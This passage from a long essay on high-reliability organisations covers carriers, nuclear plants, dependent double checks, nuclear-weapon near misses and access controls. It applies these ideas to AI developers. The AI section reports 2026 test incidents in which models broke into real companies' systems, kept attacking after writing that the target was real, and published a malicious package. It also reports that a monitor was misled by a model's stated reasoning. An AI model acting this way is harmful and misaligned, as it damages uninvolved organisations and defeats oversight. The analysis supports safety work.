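The early studies described what particular organisations did. In 1999 the organisational theorists Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld tried to identify the habits of mind behind it, which they called collective mindfulness. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* credits them with moving the subject from the structure of organisations to what people in them do from moment to moment. They named five principles, each of which needs a steady supply of information about things that nearly went wrong:

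| Principle | What it asks of people | What a near-miss report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat a small fault as a possible sign of a larger one | Small faults that somebody corrected before they did harm |
| Reluctance to simplify | Look beyond the first plausible explanation | Details that do not fit that explanation |
| Sensitivity to operations | Know what people and equipment are doing now, whatever the plan was | Places where the work no longer matches the plan |
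| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to catch errors and limit their effects | How somebody noticed the error, and what stopped it |
| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most about the problem decide, whatever their rank | Who noticed first, and whether anyone listened |

That supply failed before Three Mile Island, when the near miss at Davis-Besse led to no clear instructions for other operators.

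Near misses also provide information that an accident count does not. Let q be the probability that a crew first sets an engine wrongly and m the probability that everyone then misses the error. The rate of serious errors is q × m, which was about one in a million on the carriers. We can't tell from that rate alone whether crews rarely made errors or made many and caught nearly all of them.

A ship where q and m are both one in 1,000 has the same product, one in a million, as a ship where q is one in 100,000 and m is one in ten. But if the listeners stopped paying attention, the first ship would suffer about one serious error on each busy day of 1,000 settings, and the second about one in every 100 such days. A log of corrected errors would show the difference between the two ships.

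The Navy kept no record of setting errors that somebody corrected, because it classed them as "nonreportable". The crews clearly learned from near misses, since they retold them as sea stories and discussed them constantly, but without a record nobody could have calculated whether their vigilance was improving or declining. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant did better. Its staff convened about 130 technical review groups a year to find the underlying causes of problems, and kept investigating after the regulator would have been satisfied.

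The two organisations also treated written rules very differently. Carrier crews learned most of what they needed from one another, and their manuals mainly recorded past errors to avoid. Paul Schulman, another member of the Berkeley team, counted more than 4,500 written procedures at Diablo Canyon, and the total was growing by about 10% a year. The plant's engineers still assumed that any procedure might contain a flaw. In both organisations, people kept checking whether the rules suited the work.

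### The conditions that made it possible

Under criteria that Rochlin drew up in 1993 and Roberts reproduces, a high-reliability organisation must be both safe and productive to be allowed to continue, and cannot easily trade one for the other. It also avoids learning by trial and error because it might not get another trial after the first error. The organisations that the Berkeley team studied had four advantages that made these demands easier to meet.

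These organisations used technology that they understood well and changed cautiously. Radar operators on the aircraft carriers still logged data in grease pencil, and crews set the arresting gear by hand. The Navy generally adopted a new method only after a unit had shown at sea that it was better. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, engineers could reasonably expect to find the cause of a fault when they looked for it.

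They also had generous resources. At Diablo Canyon, some 125 people, more than a tenth of the workforce, worked on inspection, radiation protection, quality and similar tasks. At an estimated $100,000 each, they cost about $12.5 million a year, which a single reactor earned in just over five days. The utility could afford nearly any improvement for which its engineers had a good technical case, although La Porte and Thomas note that budgets had recently begun to matter more.

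Money could not easily replace long experience. When the Soviet Union was fitting out its first large nuclear carrier, Rochlin and colleagues predicted that its navy would need several training cycles of perhaps two or three years each to approach Western rates of flying, and would probably lose lives in the process. Even with decades of practice, American shipbuilders on one new carrier placed the scale model that crews use to plan aircraft movements at right angles to the real deck, so the first crew could not arrange the aircraft efficiently.

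Finally, outsiders did not tolerate failure. The NRC kept two or three inspectors at each plant and sent teams of up to 20 specialists every year, whereas each federal workplace-safety inspector covered about 1,500 to 1,700 sites. The NRC's inspectors could delay a reactor's restart, at a cost of about $100,000 an hour. They also punished a plant much more severely for a problem if they found it before the plant reported it. In one case, they found a small error in an engineering drawing filed seven years earlier, and the NRC imposed a substantial fine and made the company check all its drawings.

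This arrangement gave managers a strong reason to want bad news early. One radiation protection manager greeted inspectors with a list of the plant's four or five worst problems. PG&E also had its safety groups report to several levels of management, some of them 200 miles away in San Francisco, so that no single manager could easily suppress a finding. The company's fossil-fuel plant had far fewer such groups, which suggests that the special danger of nuclear power, and the regulation that came with it, did more to create the nuclear plant's groups than a general commitment to safety at PG&E.

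### Doubts about the evidence

The Berkeley team looked for organisations that seemed to be succeeding and then described how they worked. Roberts acknowledges that most research in the field still "selects on the dependent variable", choosing cases by the outcome it wants to explain. All the carriers may have talked constantly about each landing, but many organisations that had disasters may have talked just as constantly about their own work. Perrow made the same complaint about accident investigators, who study only the plants that failed.

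The researchers also did not settle how safe an organisation must be to qualify. Rochlin's criteria concern what society demands of an organisation and how the organisation responds, and they set no accident rate. In 1990 Roberts suggested asking how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not. An organisation would qualify if the answer was in the tens of thousands. Even 30,000 such occasions would only rule out failure rates above one in 10,000, and that rate is far too high for a reactor or anything else that could kill thousands of people.

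Roberts points out that the researchers also studied parts of organisations rather than whole ones. During the study period, the *Enterprise* ran aground on a rock off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues thought that a demanding exercise might have been partly to blame. The crew's skill at landing aircraft evidently did not protect the ship from an error on the navigation bridge, where more formal rules applied. Roberts also lists PG&E's later gas pipeline explosion at San Bruno, California, among failures to operate reliably.

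Diablo Canyon's record is also mixed. Legal Planet's *Multiple failures exposed Diablo Canyon to higher risk* (2011) recounts that a review before the plant opened found so many design and construction errors that the company risked losing billions of dollars. The company and its state regulator then agreed to tie the company's income to the plant's output, and the regulator set up an independent committee to guard against the temptation to push the reactors too hard. *Fission Stories #38* (Lochbaum, 2011) reports that the plant failed a test of its emergency core cooling system in October 2009 because of faulty valve operation, and that the NRC sanctioned the owner the following year. These events do not refute what the Berkeley team saw in 1989, but they suggest that the label "high reliability" fits a period in an organisation's history better than the organisation as a whole.

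Reliability is also different from safety. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticised both the normal-accident and the high-reliability schools, and in her wider work on system safety Leveson stresses that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. The operators at Three Mile Island reliably followed their training on the pressurizer, and doing so contributed to the accident.

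### Is slow design change the real explanation?

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer offers a different explanation of reliability, starting from a puzzle about airliners. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to be extremely improbable, which by convention means no more than one in a billion flying hours. No manufacturer could establish this by testing, because the 3/n rule would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Yet airliners have proved extraordinarily reliable.

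Downer argues that airliners became reliable because manufacturers change their designs slowly. A new airliner closely resembles its predecessors, which have flown for many millions of hours and whose accidents investigators have studied in detail. Engineers can therefore rely on the service records of similar aircraft as well as on their own calculations. Many of the lessons came from crashes. Downer doubts that a technology with few units, varied designs and intolerable accidents can become reliable in the same way, and he puts nuclear reactors in that group.

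The history of carriers partly fits his account. US naval aircraft losses fell from 776 in 1954 to seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia. In the decade after the Second World War, the Navy had to learn to fly jets from ships designed for propeller aircraft, and it adopted angled decks and new landing aids in the same era. Those improvements and many years of experience, rather than collective mindfulness, could explain much of the fall. The figures are also totals rather than rates, so some of the fall may reflect less flying.

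But manufacturers learn nothing from a long service record unless somebody reports faults, investigates them honestly and changes the design or the procedure. They must also resist introducing a more exciting design before they understand the old one. These organisational practices look much like the ones that Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld described. Downer's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that good practices can make an unfamiliar technology safe from the start.

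### What comparisons between similar operators show

If practices affect safety independently of technology, operators with the same technology should have different safety records depending on how they work. Airlines that fly the same types of aircraft do have very different accident records, although they also differ in their airports, weather and regulators.

The carrier study contains a small comparison of this kind. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's training period before deployment, and the crew had to finish training in the middle of a difficult exercise. Rochlin and colleagues judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. The ship and the rules had not changed, so the comparison supports the view that training matters. But it covers only one ship, nobody measured an error rate, and the researchers already believed training was valuable.

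La Porte and Thomas cite a 1989 analysis by Jonathan Feinstein of more than 1,000 NRC inspections at 17 nuclear plants over three years. Feinstein found that management style and the peculiarities of each plant's technology both appeared important in explaining breaches of the rules. La Porte and Thomas also cite Alfred Marcus (1988), who found that some plants adopted new safety measures before they had to. Breaches are easier to study than accidents because inspectors see them far more often, but many breaches are harmless.

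The NRC funded research into better measures. Marcus, Nichols and colleagues (1990) proposed that management affects safety through intermediate results such as efficiency, compliance, quality and innovation, which are much easier to observe than meltdowns. Haber, O'Brien and colleagues (1991) developed a method for assessing the organisational factors that affect a plant's reliability. Such work makes the theory easier to test. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) points out that an assessor could rate an organisation on the five principles before a serious failure, so hindsight could not influence the rating. A rating is useful evidence only if poorly rated organisations later have more accidents, and reactor accidents are too rare to show this quickly.

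Bad outcomes are common enough in hospitals to be measured. In 1989 the children's intensive care unit at Loma Linda University in California adopted methods from high-reliability research, and APSF (2003), the newsletter of an anaesthesia safety foundation, reports that they helped to revitalise it. *A case of the birth and death of a high reliability healthcare organisation* (Roberts and three colleagues, 2005) reports that the unit returned to a conventional medical hierarchy after a change of leadership, and that results such as mortality and readmissions worsened. This is probably the most persuasive single case, because the hospital and the type of work stayed the same while the practices were adopted and then dropped. But the change of leadership may have brought other changes too, and one unit cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Roberts's survey of the field notes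 that hospitals have not achieved uniformly reliable safety, despite years of interest in these methods.

Practices probably make some difference to how safely people run the same equipment. However, none of these studies shows that practices can reduce a catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and nobody has established that they work without the favourable conditions that carriers and nuclear plants had.

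### Could an AI developer become one?

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2019), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that in high-risk uses, people and the AI system must together function as a high-reliability organisation, with software that helps detect anomalies and near misses. He also warned against deploying AI where the surrounding organisation could not achieve this. He was mainly concerned with organisations that use AI, such as police forces. Participants in online discussions of AI safety have since asked whether the companies that build the models should also follow the example of high-reliability organisations, but they have not reached firm conclusions about which practices would transfer.

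AI developers only partly meet the condition that the technology be well understood. When someone leaves a network route open or forgets to withdraw a permission, engineers can trace the cause, as Diablo Canyon's staff would have done. When a model behaves unexpectedly, they often can't. If a review concludes with "we retrained it and the behaviour stopped", the symptom is gone, but the reviewers may not know whether the cause is too.

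The gap in experience is wider, because carrier crews caught hundreds of thousands of aircraft with gear that changed slowly, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. A record of safe tests with one model is rather weak evidence about a more capable successor. Based on Downer's argument, developers could partly remedy this by keeping the evaluation environment, access controls and monitoring as stable as possible while the models change, so that at least the safeguards build up a service record. The remedy is partial because each new model may put more strain on the safeguards, as heavier and faster jets did on the arresting gear.

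Money is less of an obstacle for the largest developers, but how much of it they spend on checking matters more. Diablo Canyon's share of staff in checking roles, more than one in ten, is a rough yardstick. An AI company could calculate the same figure by counting staff whose main job is to find faults in other people's work and who do not report to the manager of the project they are checking. Few outsiders could calculate it at present.

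Public intolerance of failure is weaker in AI, largely because failures are harder to see. Everyone on a ship knows when a jet goes over the side, but a model under test might reach an outside network without anyone noticing, and the company may be the only party able to find out. American AI developers also have no equivalent of the NRC's resident inspectors, who work on site and can delay a reactor restart. Without such inspectors, a manager who hands over a list of the company's worst problems takes a risk for little reward, whereas at Diablo Canyon it was riskier to hide problems than to disclose them.

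Some of the practices do not depend on these conditions. Without a theory of how models work, a developer can still promise not to penalise anyone who stops a test in good faith, log the configuration errors that staff catch in time, and have its safety reviewers report to someone outside the project they review. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme shows that an organisation can also make strict checks a formal condition of sending a submarine to sea.

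However, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety requires continual effort, management and repair, and that technical fixes or isolated practices cannot solve it. They also criticise rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. They say the preconditions of disaster are already widespread in the technology industry, including permanent rush, weak internal controls and cultures in which nobody wants to hear bad news. They recommend senior safety roles and rewards for people who habitually look for what is wrong. Their lessons come mostly from disasters, the opposite selection problem to the Berkeley team's, so they do not show how many rushed companies avoid disaster. Still, the Loma Linda case supports their main point, since a unit that had high-reliability practices for years lost them after its leaders changed.

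The right to stop work shows how hard it is to copy a practice. An AI company could quickly adopt the Navy's rule, but sailors use it because they have seen others halt flight operations, turn out to be wrong and suffer no penalty. If no engineer has stopped a test in a year, there may have been no sign of trouble, or engineers may not have believed they could stop one without being penalised. Managers can find out by planting a harmless fault, such as an open network route in a rehearsal with no model running, and seeing whether anyone calls a halt.

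## Double checks and shared responsibility

Carrier crews guard against a wrong arresting-gear setting by having many people listen for it. Most organisations use a simpler version, in which a second person checks the first. If each person errs in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both err in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or one in 10,000, so the second check makes failures 100 times rarer. But this calculation holds only if the second person is no more likely to err when the first has already done so, which is rarely true of people who share an office, a checklist and a deadline.

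### How dependence changes the arithmetic

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann (1983) gave safety analysts a way to allow for this in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, written for the NRC and often cited by its report number, NUREG/CR-1278. They defined five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that the second person errs when the first already has. P is the chance that the second person would err alone. With P = 0.01 for both people, the formulas give:

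| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the second person errs, given that the first did | Chance that both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19P)/20 | 6.0% | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P)/7 | 15.1% | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + P)/2 | 50.5% | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 0.01 |

The formula for moderate dependence, (1/7) × 1 + (6/7) × P, is a weighted average, where P is the second person's usual chance of error. It treats the second person as certain to repeat the first person's error in one case out of seven and as independent in the other six. If one person alone errs in 100 cases per 10,000, both err in about 15, compared with one if their errors were independent. Under high dependence both err in about 50, so the second check only halves the original error rate.

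Telling the second person to be more careful therefore achieves little. If training made this person ten times more reliable, so that P fell to 0.001, the chance of missing the first person's error under moderate dependence would fall only from 15.1% to 14.4%. Reducing the dependence from moderate to low, without anyone being more careful, would cut it from 15.1% to 6%.

Adding more checkers also prevents fewer errors than one might expect. If the third person's errors depend moderately on the second's, all three err together about once in 4,400 cases, compared with once in a million if their errors were independent. The handbook is stricter and gives no credit for more than two checkers on a routine task.

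Swain and Guttmann chose the fractions by judgement rather than fitting them to records of real errors, so the formulas are a poor guide to the failure rate of any particular double check. They do show how sharply a small amount of dependence reduces the benefit.

### What makes people fail together

The handbook tells analysts to consider how close two tasks are in time and place, how similar they are, how much stress people are under, and how they relate to one another. A junior engineer may hesitate to contradict a senior one. Two engineers who learned from the same wrong manual will make the same mistake even if they have never met. At Three Mile Island, staff closed the valves on both emergency feedwater lines for the same test, so the second line could not back up the first.

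Double checks can also fail because the second person learns the first person's answer before checking it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses at an Australian children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double checks, but rarely did them independently. Usually the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer, and there were no fewer errors with these checks than when a single nurse worked alone.

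How well people check also depends on how responsible they feel for the result. Swain and Guttmann estimated that a person making a routine check with a written list misses about one error in ten, but only about one in 1,000 when the state of the equipment affects that person's own safety. A second signature can weaken the motive to check carefully, because it gives each signer a reason to think that the other is the real safeguard.

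The best-known formal double check is the two-person rule, which the US military applies to nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon or certain critical parts, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act. In the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles, equipment enforces part of the rule, because two officers have to turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both.

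The two-person rule works best against a violation by one person, since a saboteur would need an accomplice. It protects less against a mistake that both people share. Two officers who both believe a missile carries a dummy warhead will watch each other handle it and notice nothing wrong.

### Sagan's test of the two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the US nuclear weapons system to test normal accident theory against high-reliability research. He treated them as rival theories, worked out what each would predict, and looked for dangerous incidents in declassified military histories, other archives and interviews.

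Sagan chose the system because it should have been a hard case for Perrow. The armed forces had plenty of money, strict discipline, constant training and leaders who badly wanted to avoid an accident, much the same advantages the Berkeley team found on aircraft carriers. There had also been no accidental nuclear war. Sagan reasoned that if serious near misses turned up even there, good organisation was providing less safety than it appeared to.

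He found many. In one, on 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar station in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba would strike near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. They had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Overlapping radars should have confirmed or contradicted the report, but they were not operating. Another office should have warned Moorestown about the satellite, but it had taken on different work because of the crisis. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) learned that the report was wrong when 9:02 passed without an explosion.

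The crisis that made a false warning so dangerous had also removed one of the checks on it. No analyst would find this dependence by looking at the radar station alone, and it supports Perrow's view that failures combine in unforeseen ways.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Officers then contacted the radar and satellite stations directly. The stations had detected nothing, and within about six minutes the officers had concluded that the alarm was false. Test data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system.

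Several command posts were all displaying the output of the same system, so their agreement was no stronger evidence than a single report. The radars and satellites were a real second check because they did not depend on the faulty data. NORAD later built a separate facility for testing, so that simulated attacks would no longer share a computer system with real warnings.

### La Porte's reply and the case against redundancy

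Todd La Porte objected to the test itself in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994). He said the Berkeley team had described how some organisations achieved unusual reliability and had never claimed their practices would prevent accidents. In his view, Sagan had assembled a "high reliability theory" that nobody held, and the two bodies of research complemented each other.

La Porte was right about what the team had written, since Rochlin's criteria did not specify an accident rate. But if the research makes no predictions about accidents, managers cannot cite it as proof that good practice will make a dangerous operation safe.

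Sagan also could not calculate a failure rate, because he collected near misses but had no way to count the occasions when people or equipment could have failed and did not. Both sides can cite the 1979 alarm, one because test data reached the command posts and the other because officers caught the error in minutes. No accidental war occurred in the 48 years from 1945 to 1993, but if each year is treated as a trial, the risk could still have been as high as about 6% a year under the 3/n rule.

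Sagan (2004) later examined whether backups can make things worse. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* describes three ways in which proposals to protect nuclear sites by adding guards could backfire. An extra guard might be an insider who helps thieves. Each guard might do less because they expect the others to act. Managers who feel better protected might take risks they would otherwise avoid.

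An experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968 shows how large the second effect can be. Students heard a person apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

The other listeners in the experiment were recordings, but if each person in a real group had acted independently at those rates, the chance of at least one reporting the seizure would have been 86% with two listeners (1 − 0.38²) and 84% with five (1 − 0.69⁵). The loss of individual responsibility almost exactly cancels the benefit of the extra people. Trained staff with assigned duties should do better than students hearing a stranger, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for a control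 room.

### Six nuclear missiles that nobody noticed

On 29 and 30 August 2007, a US Air Force B-52 bomber carried six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The crew believed it was moving 12 missiles with dummy warheads, six on a rack under each wing. Planners had replaced one of the scheduled racks with another, but staff in the storage bunker used an outdated paper schedule, and the missiles on one rack still had their nuclear warheads.

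Major General Richard Newton presented the findings of the Air Force inquiry that October. Five sets of people could have caught the error before take-off:

| Who | What they should have done | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Storage crew | Inspected the missiles on both racks before releasing them | Did not complete the inspection |
| Towing crew | Confirmed that the missiles had passed inspection | Arrived early, hitched up the racks and drove off |
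| Munitions control centre | Verified the status of each rack before approving the move | Approved it without verifying |
| Radar navigator | Inspected the missiles under both wings before signing for them | Looked only under the right wing, where the warheads were dummies |
| Aircraft commander | Made a final check before departure | Did not make it |

If each check independently missed such an error one time in ten, all five would miss it once in 100,000 moves. The Air Force missed it on only the sixth of 12 planned flights. Each person had some reason to assume that somebody earlier in the chain had looked, and people later in the chain had more earlier checks to rely on. On Swain and Guttmann's scale, this would count as high dependence at best.

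Guards and the two-person rule apply to missiles that people know to be nuclear. Because these missiles were wrongly labeled, the bomber also stood without the required guard overnight at Minot and for several hours at Barksdale. About 36 hours after the missiles had left the bunker, a munitions crew at Barksdale that had taken no part in the earlier checks noticed that some of them looked unusual.

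The Minot flight can be explained without Perrow's theory, because the missiles did not interact in a baffling way and any one of the five checks, done properly, would have stopped them. The flight better fits Sagan's later argument and the claim that procedural safeguards fail under identifiable conditions. A single cause, the belief that the warheads were dummies, undermined at least seven protections, counting the guards and the two-person rule.

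### Anthropic and its contractor

In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic discovered that a safeguard it shared with a contractor had failed in a similar way. The contractor, Irregular, is an Israeli company that tests AI models' hacking abilities before release. In the affected tests, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what went wrong.

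Anthropic started reviewing its test runs only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. The internet connection was open, so no model had to defeat a barrier to get out.

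Four of the six runs belonged to one incident. Irregular had unwittingly given its fictional target the name of a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target, so it attacked the real website and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

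In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package stayed there for about an hour, and fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

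Anthropic had told every model in the instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's test machines were connected. Neither company knew about the connection, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between them. Anthropic acknowledges that both could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, monitored the tests in real time, or read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards.

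Two expert organisations were nominally responsible for the isolation, but neither had adequately checked it. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It had spent the spring on a large security drive, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but said this work had missed evaluations, above all those run by third parties. When two organisations share responsibility, a check is easily missed because each can assume it is the other's job.

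The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor measure of the safeguard because it does not separate runs in which the isolation held from runs in which the connection was open but the model happened not to use it. Judging the isolation would require the number of environments with an open connection, which Anthropic does not give.

### The review that missed an incident

The first count was also incomplete. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems. That brought the total to seven runs. The July review had relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from environments with internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation that had agreed to investigate.

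Preparing evidence for an outsider thus turned up something that Anthropic's own review had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe or worse. Using one Anthropic model to judge the conduct of others may make the check less independent, which is a good reason to want METR's opinion too.

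Anthropic's explanation changed over the same weeks. On 30 July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of **alignment**, meaning the training that should make a model act as its developer intends. By 31 August it described a failure of operational security and two alignment failures: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

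Both explanations matter here, because the model was the last operator that could have noticed the open connection. Like the second nurse in Westbrook's study, it had received the answer in advance. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to judge the systems real.

Misinformation does not fully explain what happened, however. Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident, giving it stronger signs that it was on the real internet. The model admitted more often that it might do harm, but its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looks less impressive because it kept attacking in most reruns of similar tests. Correct information would probably have prevented some of the harm, but a developer could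 not safely rely on the model as a second check.

Software meant to monitor the models had the same dependence. One of Anthropic's monitors, run afterwards on the Mythos 5 transcript, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Checks on people can fail in the same way when the checker knows too much about what the person being checked was thinking.

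METR's investigation should provide an account from outside the companies. Its initial agreement ran for eight weeks and gave it access to transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR researchers access to its internal systems and waived its right to block their publications, except for narrow categories of information. METR published a report on 5 November, but it concerned Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is separate from the probe into the hacking incidents. Until METR publishes its findings on those incidents, the details come largely from what the companies have chosen to disclose.

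### One contractor and four developers

OpenAI, another Irregular customer, had an incident with the same pattern as Anthropic's. OpenAI (2026) said on 4 August that Irregular had told it about the incident six days earlier. OpenAI's models were supposed to have no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured, and a model attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target.

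Meta's case involved a model called Muse Spark 1.1. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Meta confirmed an evaluator's misconfiguration and a breach of one unnamed company. It adds that Meta did not confirm a press claim that the model had also altered the company's internal systems. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) identifies the evaluator as Irregular and quotes its spokesperson as saying that the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

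Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test run by Irregular in May. One of the companies had the same name as the fictional target, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google said that the model stopped in all three cases, and that it had not thought public disclosure necessary because the companies suffered no damage. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then said Google's breaches were part of the same issue as the others, and that it had told all the developers in late July.

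The contractor's involvement in all four cases is well established. Two other events from the same summer should not be added to the list, though they often are. OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face was separate, although The Irish Times links Irregular to it. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that models had gone beyond the limits of its tests, but it had deliberately given them internet access.

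It is harder to say what the shared cause was. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which staff failed to notice that a fictional company's name matched a real website. Different developers' models attacked that site, so the same organisation may appear in several of the disclosures. But Anthropic says its three original incidents came from three different scenarios. The open connection can explain all the incidents, including the software package and the scan of 9,000 targets, which a name clash cannot explain.

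Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause does not make several attacks a single incident, and that an outsider could not test anything in Irregular's account. Irregular gave no total number of incidents and few technical details.

In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave slightly more detail in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He blamed human error and time pressure, and said staff had not set up the isolation as intended because of a misunderstanding. He called the fix "very straightforward" and said it took less than a day. Yet Anthropic's first incident was in January, and nobody found the problem until July.

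In a **common-cause failure**, one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards together. What happened across the four companies was at least a single fault in a shared supplier, but calling it a common-cause failure stretches the term, because the four developers' tests were never backups for one another. If each developer ran its own tests and had an independent 1% chance of leaving one connected in a given year, the chance that all four would do so that year would be one in 100 million. If all four relied on one contractor with the same 1% chance, it would be one in 100.

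The term fits well within each test. Isolation was one safeguard, and the model's reluctance to attack real organisations should have been another. The open connection removed the first. At the same time, the false belief that the machines were offline weakened the second and gave staff at both companies less reason to look for signs of outside traffic. Much the same thing happened at Minot, where people skipped the precautions for nuclear weapons because they thought no nuclear weapons were present.

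Sharing a contractor had one advantage. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told other customers within days. Four developers with separate faults would each have had to find their own.

### Making the second check independent

Irregular points out that the attacks were hard to spot in its logs because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because hacking tests are full of activity that looks suspicious anyway. It adds that customers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours. These are fair reasons why reading logs is difficult, but trying to send traffic out before each test would have exposed the open connection without any logs.

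Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. They must also have the model, under close supervision, look for weaknesses in the test environment. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, had suggested a similar use of the model in BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*. Partners must also confirm that each challenge can be solved, because a model that cannot reach its target is more likely to look elsewhere.

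Anthropic also changed its prompts, which used to state that the model had no internet access. That became false when somebody misconfigured a machine. Partners should now tell the model not to use the internet. This instruction still applies if the isolation fails, so one misconfiguration no longer invalidates both safeguards. It will help only if the model obeys, which the Mythos 5 incident gives some reason to doubt.

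These rules still don't guarantee two independent checks. If the contractor verifies the isolation and the developer only receives a confirmation, only the contractor has checked it. If both run the same script, an error in the script will affect both checks. A better arrangement would make the contractor responsible for closing the connection and a named person at the developer responsible for trying to connect out from the isolated system, using a different method and without first seeing the contractor's result.

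The companies could measure how dependent the two checks are by planting faults, like those used to test whether staff will stop a run. Each time the first checker missed a fault, they would record whether the second found it. A second checker who misses three out of 20 such faults is close to Swain and Guttmann's moderate level of dependence. With so few trials the estimate would be rough, but it would be better than assuming the checks are independent.

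Developers also need to be able to check past test runs. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator that discovers a faulty configuration months later can tell a customer which of its tests were affected. This would require a record of the configuration used in every run, which a developer could use to find the runs that had an open connection, instead of searching millions of transcripts for signs that a model had found one.

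## Access controls

Access controls keep most people out of a position to make an error, whereas double checks catch errors after they are made. Locks, passwords and fences rely on people to decide who gets a key, when to take it back, and whether to mend the fence, even though they look like engineered barriers.

An access control has five steps: the organisation identifies whoever requests access, authorises or refuses the request, limits what that person or program can reach, records what they do, and revokes the permission when it is no longer needed. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes a strict version for people who work with nuclear weapons. Officials interview each candidate and examine their background, health, qualifications and personnel file. A certifying official then decides whether the candidate is reliable enough. Only people certified this way may go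 near a weapon without an escort, and even they must follow the two-person rule. Officials re-evaluate them periodically and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard.

At an AI company, the same steps might protect model weights like this:

| Step | What software can do | What somebody must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Demand a password and a hardware key | Keep both private, and never lend them to a colleague in a hurry |
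| Authorise | Hold the request until a manager approves it | Ask why the person needs access |
| Limit | Open only the files that a role allows | Define narrow roles, and redraw them when projects change |
| Record | Log every time an account opens or copies a file | Read the log |
| Revoke | Delete the permission | Notice that the person has changed jobs or the project has ended |

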